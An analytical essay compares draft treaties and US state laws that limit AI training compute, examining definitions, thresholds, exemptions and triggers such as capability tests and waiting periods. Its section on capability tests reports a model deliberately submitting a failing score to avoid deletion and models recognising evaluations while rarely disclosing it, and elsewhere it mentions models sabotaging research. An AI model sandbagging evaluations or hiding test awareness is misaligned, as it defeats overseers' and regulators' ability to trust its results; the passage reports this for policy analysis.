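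The clause also gives the developer no way to prove the opposite. EU law contains a weaker presumption, that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer can submit evidence against this to the European Commission, such as test results or details of the model's design. If officials intend to reject the evidence, the developer can see a draft decision, respond to it and inspect the file. The procedure still favours the regulator, because the burden of proof is on the developer, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the extra duties continue to apply in the meantime.

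A mistake under the EU rule means some testing and paperwork for a company. Under the MIRI draft, a mistake could lead to sanctions or, as a last resort, an attack on a data centre, although Article I commits states to a dispute process meant to avoid unnecessary action of this kind. Article IV also has a milder rule, under which a state that discovers a run over the limits must report and halt it, but the run may resume if the international body approves. This fits poorly with the presumption that such a run is meant to produce superintelligence, because nobody who really believed that would approve it.

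The clause could harm individuals most if governments copied it into criminal law. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence to the detriment of everyone else. If the presumption were added to such a law, prosecutors would no longer have to prove that the attempt was deliberate.

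A better clause would keep the immediate halt but let the developer contest the presumption afterwards. This would reduce safety very little, because the danger comes from letting the run continue, and the halt stops the run regardless of its purpose.

### What counts as AI and as a training run

The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters with "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Gradient-based methods, the standard approach, correct the parameters step by step. The word "other" covers methods such as evolutionary search, where software tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. The definition's listed examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which software rewards successful attempts) and self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself. A developer therefore cannot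 escape the rule by renaming a late stage of training.

The definition excludes anything that leaves a model's parameters unchanged. A developer can therefore make an existing model more capable without a training run, by giving it better tools or more time to reason. One borderline case is merging, in which engineers average the parameters of two models. This produces a new model with almost no computation and arguably without any "search" or "learning".

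A more serious problem is that the draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Scher and colleagues say they meant this limit for models that exist before the treaty, but Article IV applies it to all post-training. Suppose a developer pre-trains a new model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and post-trains it with 2 × 10^23. The total is half the general limit of 10^24, yet the post-training is illegal. Another developer could spend 9 × 10^23 on pre-training and 9 × 10^22 on post-training, almost twice as much in all, and inspectors could approve both stages. For no evident safety reason, the text penalises developers who put much of their computation into post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

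The European Commission avoids this by treating everything a developer does to a model, from the start of the large pre-training run onwards, as part of a single model's lifecycle. A treaty could do the same for new models and keep the separate limit for old ones. It would still need rules for adding up the compute from each stage, and those rules belong with the method of counting FLOP.

The scope of the ban and its exemptions depends on how the treaty defines AI. The MIRI draft covers any computer system whose tasks call for thought, planning, learning or action, whether in the physical world, among people or online. Scher and colleagues adapted this definition from an American bill to protect whistleblowers and admit that it is "possibly too broad", since it could include spellcheckers and image recognition. They kept it broad because a treaty that covered only today's machine learning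 might encourage researchers to look for a different route to superintelligence that the definition missed. Miotti and Wasil's definition is at least as broad and counts a system as AI if it fits any one of six descriptions.

This breadth does no harm to most software, such as spellcheckers, because training it takes less than 10^22 FLOP and the limits never apply. But the definition could cover large scientific computations. Climate scientists tune the constants in their simulations by searching for values that reproduce past weather, and a supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second passes 10^22 in less than three hours. Under this text, American and Chinese inspectors would have to settle the philosophical question of whether the simulation "learns" before the scientists could start. Article VIII, which restricts research, expressly encourages climate modelling, but the training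 limits in Article IV contain no matching exception. A short annex listing kinds of computing that are not AI would solve most of the problem.

### Carve-outs, approved techniques and existing models

The MIRI draft lets its international body authorise "specific carveouts", or exemptions, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for others that its director considers safe. An exemption can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for smaller runs that would otherwise need a full review. The United States and China can each veto an exemption. The draft contains no test of safety beyond the director's judgement and no deadline for a decision, so a hospital consortium with a promising model could wait indefinitely.

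*Article IV*, the corresponding text on the book's website, is easier on applicants in some ways. Exemptions need a two-thirds vote of the governing council, but an ordinary monitored run is approved if the international body doesn't respond within 30 days. The body can extend that period as often as it likes, and the applicant can only appeal. The November draft requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Approval by default protects developers if the body is slow or obstructive, but it would also let dangerous runs through whenever the body had more applications than it could read, which seems the worse failure in such a treaty.

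Exemptions by purpose are also hard to keep narrow. Aguirre notes that a driving system, a likely candidate for exemption, needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road. He also expects that developers under a compute limit might spend half of it on general pre-training and half on a specialty. A company could apply in good faith for an exemption for driving or medicine and end up with a model that is good at many other things. An exemption would be safer if it specified the permitted training data and the model's outputs as well as its purpose.

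The draft's list of approved techniques, by contrast, narrows what developers may do in runs that are otherwise legal. Any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on this AI Technique Whitelist, which the international body maintains. Inspectors check the code against it. Scher and colleagues want the list because an unfamiliar method in a declared run would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. The version on the book's website has no such requirement.

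A list of permitted methods is easier to enforce than a list of banned ones, because nobody has to foresee every dangerous invention. But every new method is illegal at this scale until officials add it, including harmless ones and ones that would make models safer. The list's effect also depends on how specifically it describes each technique. Approving "transformers", the family of designs behind current language models, would permit thousands of variants, some much more efficient than others, while approving only particular variants would require researchers to apply for every small change.

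The draft lets people go on using models that already exist and limits only further training. Scher and colleagues report that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025, and developers had published the parameters of many, which can't be recalled. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Miotti and Wasil, makes no exception for existing models. It would oblige states to prohibit the "possession and use" of systems above 10^24 FLOP as well as their development, so police would have to search private hard drives for copies. Miotti and Wasil also want a future agency to study highly powerful systems, but they include no exception that would allow the agency to possess them.

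Treating models more leniently if they are finished before a set date gives developers a reason to hurry. Under the MIRI draft, a company that finishes a giant model the day before the treaty takes effect may keep running it, while a competitor halfway through training one may add at most 10^23 FLOP. Negotiations could therefore set off the largest burst of training yet. States could reduce this incentive by applying the limits from the day they announce the talks.

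### How the EU leaves out specialised models

The EU faced a similar problem when it wrote special duties for general-purpose models, because it did not want those duties to apply to the makers of chess programs. The AI Act's definition refers to "significant generality" and a wide range of tasks. The European Commission considered it impossible to list the tasks precisely and used two steps instead.

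Under the first step, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. The second step corrects mistakes by excluding models that pass the first step but can do only a narrow set of tasks, and including models that fail it but are very versatile.

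The Commission gives several hypothetical models as examples, most of them trained with 10^24 FLOP. A chess model and a weather-forecasting model fail the first step because they produce neither language nor images from text. A speech transcriber passes the first step because its output is text, but fails the second because it can only transcribe. A music generator also passes the first step and fails the second, even though it can sing lyrics. The Commission's reasoning is less convincing for a model that sharpens images. It says the model passes the first step because it generates images, but the test requires images made from text, and this model starts from another image. The model fails the second step anyway. In a treaty, the same mistake could lead two governments to dispute whether a run was legal.

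Output type is especially useful for a treaty because inspectors can check it before training. The developer has to decide in advance what goes into a model and what comes out. The range of tasks is harder to judge early, but the training data give a good indication. Training on text from the whole internet will teach a model a little about every subject, including chemistry, which a model trained only on recordings and transcripts is unlikely to learn.

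The EU's test misses systems that act without using language. A model trained on thousands of different video games produces only button presses, and a robot's model produces only movements, yet either might become a capable general agent. Aguirre classes MuZero, which learned several games without being told the rules, as both general and highly intelligent. The EU can correct such cases once the model exists, but a ban on training needs to catch them earlier. A drafter who borrows the EU's test should therefore exempt listed specialties, such as transcription and weather forecasting, rather than every model that produces no language.

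Specialised models can also be dangerous in other ways. Aguirre would put an expert virology model under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive. A treaty that covers only superintelligence could leave that model to national law, but negotiators should at least make that choice deliberately.

### Six cases under two drafts

The table applies two drafts to the same six runs. Both place their main prohibition at 10^24 FLOP, so most of the differences come from the wording. The run sizes are assumptions chosen to show how the rules work. The first run is about as large as Grok 4's, and the second is close in size to that of ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024. The fifth starts from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published parameters, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

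| Training run | Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | MIRI, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier language model, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Protein model, 1.1 × 10^24 | Prohibited | Prohibited without an exemption |
| Driving model, 3 × 10^23 | Legal with safeguards | Needs approval, which an exemption could make easier |
| Speech transcriber, 2 × 10^24 | Prohibited | Prohibited without an exemption |
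| Post-training of DeepSeek-V3, 2 × 10^23 | Prohibited, as is keeping the original model | Prohibited without an exemption |
| University test of a new training method, 2 × 10^22 | Legal with safeguards | Prohibited until the method is on the approved list |

Only the frontier model is treated as everyone would expect under a treaty against superintelligence. The protein model is illegal by default under both drafts, although Article VIII of MIRI's draft encourages research on drug discovery. AlphaFold would have fallen below every threshold in either text. Aguirre puts its training compute at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's, which implies roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Specialised models were once small enough to stay below a compute limit without any exemption, but the largest of them no longer are.

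The drafts treat the transcriber most harshly relative to the danger it poses. It is a narrow tool that the EU would leave out of its rules for general-purpose models, yet both drafts prohibit it. The MIRI draft doesn't mention transcription among its possible exemptions, so the developer would have to persuade the director that transcription belongs with the other safe activities, and an objection from either the United States or China could still block the exemption.

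The MIRI draft prohibits a training run on DeepSeek-V3 that would be legal, with approval, if it produced a new model from scratch. The difference makes sense because the same computation adds to the abilities of a model that is already strong. The EU uses a relative measure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for DeepSeek-V3 would be 10^24 FLOP. A relative measure suits a law about paperwork, but in a ban it would give the most freedom to people who modify the most powerful models, since a third of Grok 4's training compute is more than 10^26 FLOP.

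The university's experiment is the smallest run in the table, but the MIRI draft treats it more strictly than the driving model, which is fifteen times larger, because the experiment is novel. Miotti and Wasil would allow it, but their safeguards start at 10^21 FLOP, and a run of that size costs about $600 at the prices used earlier. They give outside audits and formal risk assessments as examples of what a developer might have to show, and either would cost far more than the experiment.

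An exemption for listed specialties, decided in advance from the data and the type of output, would allow the transcriber and the protein model and might remove the need to review the driving model. But a company could cheat by declaring a transcriber and training a chatbot. Inspectors could detect this under the MIRI draft, which already gives them the code and access to all the training data. If a treaty only let them count chips or measure electricity, they could not tell the two apart.

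## Choosing what to measure

Nobody can measure how close a training run is to producing superintelligence, so a treaty has to use a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for the danger. A trigger is the value of the proxy at which a rule starts to apply. Most treaty drafts use training compute as the proxy. In 2026, American legislators and researchers also proposed rules based on a developer's spending, the share of its chips that it uses for research, and how long it must wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

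### Five tests for a trigger

The measure that triggers a ban on training must meet five requirements. Inspectors must be able to learn its value before the dangerous system exists. Runs above the threshold must usually be more dangerous than runs below it. Two honest engineers with the same records should arrive at about the same number. A rival state should be able to check that number with access that both governments can accept. Finally, a developer should not be able to lower the number much without lowering the danger too.

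The table roughly rates six candidates. None passes every test, and those most directly tied to the danger tend to be the hardest for a rival to check.

| Candidate | Known in advance | Tracks the danger | Countable | A rival can check it | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Roughly | Mostly | With access to the chips | Partly |
| Capability tests | No | Fairly well | Yes | With access to the model | No |
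| Spending or revenue | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Waiting time | No, the model exists | Weakly | Yes | From inside the company | Partly |
| Research share of compute | Yes | Weakly | Disputed | From inside the company | Partly |
| Outside estimate of risk | Partly | In principle | No | Only by trusting the assessors | Depends on the assessors |

A waiting time or a research share limits what a developer may do, but a law still needs another measure, usually compute or money, to determine which developers it covers.

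### Training compute

A developer has to reserve chips before a large run, and the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run give a good estimate of total compute. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that developers are therefore less likely to violate a compute limit by accident than a capability limit, which they could pass without expecting to. Inspectors can also verify the total by monitoring the chips, but they would need access because estimates from outside are too rough.

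Compute is a weaker guide to danger. How weak depends on whether developers keep using the same methods and data.

Compute can predict test scores well. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) tested this by fitting curves to training runs below a cut-off in FLOP and using them to predict the benchmark scores of runs above it. A forecast counted as successful if its average error was under 10 per cent of the true score, or less than six points on a score of 60. The simplest curve, a power law relating compute directly to the score, succeeded over the widest range of cut-offs. Two-stage methods needed much larger runs to become reliable.

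This helps a company planning its next model more than it helps a treaty, which has to cover every developer for years. MIRI warns that scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and that both are improving rapidly.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and separates the effect of compute from the effects of developer and release date. More compute was associated with higher scores throughout, but the effect was less than half as strong among major developers' larger runs as among their smaller ones (0.47 against 1.10, on a log-odds scale). An increase in compute that would raise a small run's score from 50 to 75 per cent would raise a large run's score from 50 to only about 61. Faulty exam questions, which limit how high a model can score, may explain some of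 this difference.

The release date mattered more than that increase in compute. Among the larger runs, a model released between October 2023 and June 2024 outperformed an earlier one with the same compute by the equivalent of a rise from 50 to 68 per cent. The developer also mattered, but its effect would be hard to write into a rule. DeepSeek got less out of its compute than the study's reference developer in smaller runs and more in larger ones.

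Sara Hooker, then a machine-learning researcher at Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk was too uncertain, and was changing too fast, for fixed thresholds to work. One of the paper's examples was Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that outperformed Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion and was released the year before. Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the reduction in compute, because Meta trained its smaller model on about four times as much text. Measured in FLOP, Llama took roughly a fifth as much compute to train as Falcon. But even a fivefold reduction in less than a year is a serious problem for a treaty meant to last.

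Legislators still kept using compute. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a frontier AI bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones it covered. A year later he signed S.B. 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. Later models such as GPT-5 have borne out much of Hooker's argument, but the companies that lead on capability are still among those with the most chips, which suggests that compute continues to matter.

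A developer can also get a capable model cheaply by starting from an existing one. In distillation, for instance, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado lists this among several techniques that give a smaller model much of a larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost, so that equally capable models may fall under different rules. This is a large gap in a law on AI misuse but a smaller one in a ban on superintelligence, because a distilled model is usually no better than the model it learned from.

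The research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty would make compute a better proxy for a model's capabilities, because little else that affects them could change. But the treaty would then have to regulate what scientists may study.

### Capability tests

If the worry is what a system can do, the obvious choice is to measure its capabilities. Benchmarks do this with standard sets of questions or tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, so analysts can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Dangerous-capability tests look for particular abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, breaking into computers or doing AI research without people.

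Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, define frontier models by capability and update the definition regularly. The EU's AI Act already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. LawAI, a legal research institute, sees a parallel in the approval of generic drugs, where American regulators compare a new product with one they have already approved. A treaty could make a simple comparison of this kind by forbidding any model better than the best one that exists on the day it is signed. That reference point would stay fixed, whereas under a law that lets progress continue it moves as models improve.

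Inspectors could apply a capability limit only once training had begun, and there are growing reasons to doubt that the tests would give reliable results. Companies now want high scores, which attract customers, but under a capability limit they would want low scores on inspectors' tests. Making a model fail a test is much easier than making it pass. A developer could leave whatever the test examines out of the final training, then add it after the inspectors had gone.

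The model may also underperform without its developer telling it to. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a case in which a model worked out every answer correctly, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. A model must recognise that it is being tested to do this reliably, and recent models are good at that. IAPS reports that in trials by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. It disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

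According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The model did not necessarily conclude that it was being tested, and the figure would mean less if it considered the possibility just as often in ordinary work. Still, an inspector who saw good behaviour or a low score from such a model would not know how far to trust the result.

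A high score on a capability test is much better evidence of what a model can do than a low score, since a model can score below its ability but can't easily score above it. Capability tests are therefore more useful for catching dangerous models that fall below a compute threshold than for clearing large training runs that exceed it.

### Spending, revenue and the American definitions

A rule can also be based on the company instead of the training run. The Carnegie Endowment paper on domestic law proposes triggers such as a developer's total yearly spending on AI research or on compute, and would aim much of the regulation at the company's procedures instead of at individual models. This has an advantage over counting FLOP in a single run, because a company's research spending includes the experiments that make the next model cheaper to train, which a limit on the final run does not cover.

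The cost of a single training run makes a poor trigger because it falls over time. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the price of training a model with 10^26 FLOP would drop from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. By early 2025 Anthropic had already trained Claude 3.7 with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP for a few tens of millions of dollars. S.B. 1047 and the first version of New York's law both required a training cost of at least $100 million as well as 10^26 FLOP. As chips became cheaper, a developer could have exceeded the compute threshold but escaped coverage because its run cost less than $100 million.

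Three states now have frontier AI laws. California's S.B. 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally included a cost floor and a separate category for distilled models, but legislators replaced both with California's language in March 2026. Illinois's S.B. 315 matches that language, according to Maldonado. The three laws now differ mostly in the duties they impose. For example, Illinois requires outside evaluation, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used it.

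| Law or bill | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53, New York RAISE Act as amended, Illinois S.B. 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Strictest duties from $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute, or a distilled model costing $5 million | No separate test |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (bill) | More than $5 million in compute | More than $100 million in compute over 12 months |
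| EU AI Act, top tier | More than 10^25 FLOP, or chosen by officials | No separate test |

The number of models each rule covers depends heavily on the exponent in its compute threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's list had three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 covered about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10^26. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for either number and cites Epoch AI projections of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Such a threshold can be too broad and too narrow at once, since the American one also misses most of the Claude models of 2026, some of which were among the best in the world.

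A California bill introduced in December 2026, AB 1, would toughen S.B. 53 and lower its threshold to the EU's 10^25 FLOP, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has objected to the same figure in a federal bill that Anthropic drafted, arguing that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $6 million at the prices used earlier, so Sacks has a point if compute is the only criterion. Adding a condition on the developer's size, as California does, would spare most start-ups.

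### Three plans for slowing AI research

Several American proposals from 2026 try to slow the use of AI to build better AI. They respond to the fear of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next. Limiting the size of a single training run does little about this if the systems mainly discover better methods, so the proposals regulate how companies use their chips and models.

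*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, August 2026) sets out four options. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. A government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute for inference for outside customers.

Under the second option, companies could resume training but would have to devote a minimum share of their compute to customers and another to safety research, perhaps 70 and 25 per cent. That would leave at most 5 per cent for everything else, including secret work on more capable models. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares. Each company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share, so it would have little reason to do its most valuable research there. The auditors therefore would not have to decide whether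 a project was really about safety, a question on which experts often disagree. Officials would track progress with an index such as Epoch AI's and adjust the shares if models improved too quickly.

The third option limits which models may do AI research. Lifland and colleagues recommend it as an alternative to the compute shares and suggest allowing only models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. This would slow the feedback from one generation of models to the next and delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself.

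Lifland and colleagues consider the last option, a ceiling on risk, the best if governments could carry it out well. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's activities, and the company would have to stay below a limit, for example a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could then earn more freedom by using safer methods, even inefficient ones. But a company that stayed at that limit all year would have about an 11 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Assessors would also have no record of past extinctions from which to calculate the risk, so two competent assessors could differ by a factor of a hundred. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this subjectivity makes the option more vulnerable to incompetent or malicious governments.

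Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan is milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) names five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He opposes a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

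Under the proposed speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it for internal AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also delayed its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

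Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January but has to wait 60 days before using it. Its engineers keep working with the previous model until 2 March, so they lose little if that model is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the rule to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. These estimates depend on a speculative model of how fast AI research accelerates, but any short wait would have a small effect because researchers could keep using a model almost as good. The nine-month wait suggested in August would hold them back much further.

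The third plan is a California bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) examined it two days later in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, which makes their long list of its weaknesses more persuasive.

SB 27 applies to "very large frontier developers", which are companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From April 2027, such a developer could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier research. It would also have to wait for a set period after last changing a new model's parameters before using the model to automate research. During the wait, it could still test the model,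 train it further and sell access to it. The bill leaves both the percentage and the period blank.

Developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among research, risk reduction and serving customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). From July 2027, California's emergency office could also require a minimum share of compute for safety or slow progress in other ways.

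The largest loophole is that both the cap and the wait cover only models above 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think that a newly trained model below that threshold can probably beat the older, larger models that a wait of several months would allow. A company could therefore do its research with small new models and ignore the wait. Spending on those models would not count towards the $1 billion either, so the bill might not cover some companies at all.

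The bill also lets each developer choose how to count operations. Different types of chips, running at different numerical precisions, perform very different numbers of operations for the same useful work. A company could make its research share look small through its choice of which chips to use for research and how to count their operations. It could also sell a new model to a start-up, which could then do the research outside the cap and without the wait. Independent checks of the reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

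California could fix most of this with amendments, and a regulator that suspects cheating there can at least go to court. The problem might also disappear if Congress passes a draft bill that, according to Newsweek, would override state laws on AI development for three years.

### What a treaty between rivals can borrow

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the three state laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and considers this the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A developer wrongly covered by such a law writes some unnecessary documents, and if the law misses a dangerous model, the public learns less than it should. Either mistake would do more harm under a ban, so a treaty may need a more accurate definition than California's.

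Domestic regulators can also begin with some trust. S.B. 53 lets companies design their own risk management and gives government bodies ways to verify what the companies report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on carrying out the law, recommends this approach to other governments. A company that lies to California risks penalties, and the law protects employees who report it. Under a treaty, the United States could not count on an engineer in a Chinese military laboratory to report a violation, or on a Chinese court to act on the complaint, and China would have similar doubts about the United States.

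Spending and revenue are much less useful for comparing AI projects in different countries. A military project has no revenue. A state-owned company may get chips, electricity and buildings below cost, so its accounts would show a far smaller budget than those of an American company doing the same work. A treaty could instead count chips and electricity directly, because they are harder to disguise than prices.

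Limiting each country to the same percentage of its compute would cause a different dispute, because it would favour countries with more chips. Five per cent of a large stock can be more than 50 per cent of a small one. The United States has far more chips than China, so equal percentages would preserve its lead in research. A country could also raise its allowance by building more data centres. Rivals would probably insist on absolute limits.

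Waiting times seem more neutral, since a 90-day wait is the same for both countries. Inspectors checking them would need records of how a company's own engineers use its newest model every day, though, and these would show a rival what the company is working on, which is among the things it most wants to hide.

Placing evaluators inside companies is the most promising practice for a treaty to borrow. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some, and AB 1 would have the state assign them to large developers. A treaty could give a mixed team the same access to a few sites, though both governments would worry about spying. Publication is also useful because a rival can read published code without entering the building, but it suits safety research much better than the methods behind a frontier model.

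Treaty drafters should be careful about copying the way American laws combine their conditions. SB 27 covers a developer only if it exceeds both a spending threshold and a compute threshold, so a company can escape the law by staying below either one. This protects small firms, which is reasonable in a law that can be amended next year. A ban on superintelligence needs its conditions joined by "or", so that meeting any one of them is enough. The EU does something similar when it lets officials add a model below its compute threshold to the top tier. Under a treaty, inspectors could block any run above the compute limit before it started, and halt a smaller one if its model scored too high on capability tests during training. This would catch more projects that are harmless, so the treaty would need a quick way to release them.

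## Setting the threshold and changing it later

Published proposals for a limit on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. The treaty Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023 and the MIRI draft would both ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre would ban it only above 10^27. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in several plans and lists the same 10^27 for *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan that Miotti co-wrote.

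*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments halt large training runs. It mentions 10^25 FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling, but a later paper that Koopmanschap also worked on lists 10^25 FLOP as the proposal's threshold for a ban.

| Proposal | Ban above | Lighter duties above | Models known to exceed the ban |
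|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 (safeguards) | 50 to 100 in mid-2025 |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI), 2025 | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 (approval and monitoring) | 50 to 100 in mid-2025 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 | None | 33 in mid-2025 |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) | None in public data |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 (registration) | None in public data |

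The counts in the last column are rough and somewhat old. The number of models above 10^24 FLOP has surely grown since mid-2025, because such a run costs only about $600,000. The figure for 10^25, from Epoch AI's 2025 list, is higher than the total of about 18 that CSIS reported from Epoch AI's data in May 2026, so the two counts probably treat uncertain estimates differently.

Grok 4, the largest model in Epoch AI's public summary, was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP would not have prevented any known model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so their successors could use ten times as much compute and remain legal.

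Aguirre noted in March 2025 that 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a system. If the largest runs have kept growing at their earlier pace, some company has since passed that limit. In that case, a treaty using it would have restricted no existing model in March 2025 but would now set its threshold below the frontier.

### The belief behind each number

Aguirre accepts a cap as high as 10^27 FLOP because he wants it to stop only a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that it might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems, and that only a quite low cap would prevent AGI capable of disrupting a whole society. He leaves those systems to liability and licensing. Anyone who relies on his cap has to believe that 10^27 FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence with present methods.

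*A Narrow Path* also sets a high threshold for its ban and requires licenses for a wide range of training below it. Its first phase aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Two years earlier, Miotti had set the threshold a thousand times lower. Better methods are normally a reason to lower a limit, so they don't explain the increase. Two possible explanations are that the 2023 treaty also banned human-level AI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence, and that the largest training runs had grown greatly in the meantime.

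The earlier treaty gives no calculation to support its threshold of 10^24. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* calls both its thresholds "imperfect proxies" and expects states to lower them. Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise focus mostly on the mechanisms of a pause and leave the exact number to others. They think the danger is close, however, and cite a forecast that the leading companies could cross critical thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028.

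MIRI has explained its numbers in the most detail. It does not consider today's frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense, but it doesn't know how much further developers could go before their models became dangerous.

### How MIRI arrived at 10^24

MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Scaling laws can't provide the answer by themselves, because they predict only a model's error in guessing the next token. Someone would also have to show what level of error corresponds to an ability such as running a research laboratory or planning a war.

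Researchers have only rough ways to judge what a model can do from its error. They can estimate the error level at which people could no longer tell the model's text from a human's. They can also relate error to test scores, and test scores to real work, but many models that do well on tests disappoint in practice.

The limits are therefore a gamble, as MIRI acknowledges. States would be betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the methods known when the treaty begins, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with methods developed secretly afterwards, since inspectors would not look at smaller runs. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake hard. A reader who doubts the danger, or thinks it is very distant, could accept the same uncertainty and still prefer a higher limit with regular reviews.

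Developers have trained models with up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP without producing a superintelligence, so that much compute was evidently not enough with the methods used. MIRI wants a limit well below this because some models may already be close to dangerous abilities. AI companies have said they can't rule out that their models would substantially help a novice make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If many people had such a researcher, restrictions on research would also be much harder to enforce.

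MIRI's draft sets the threshold for its ban slightly below the compute used to train two near-frontier models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a limit below what states already have. The parallel is loose, since the MIRI draft lets people keep the models that exceed its limit.

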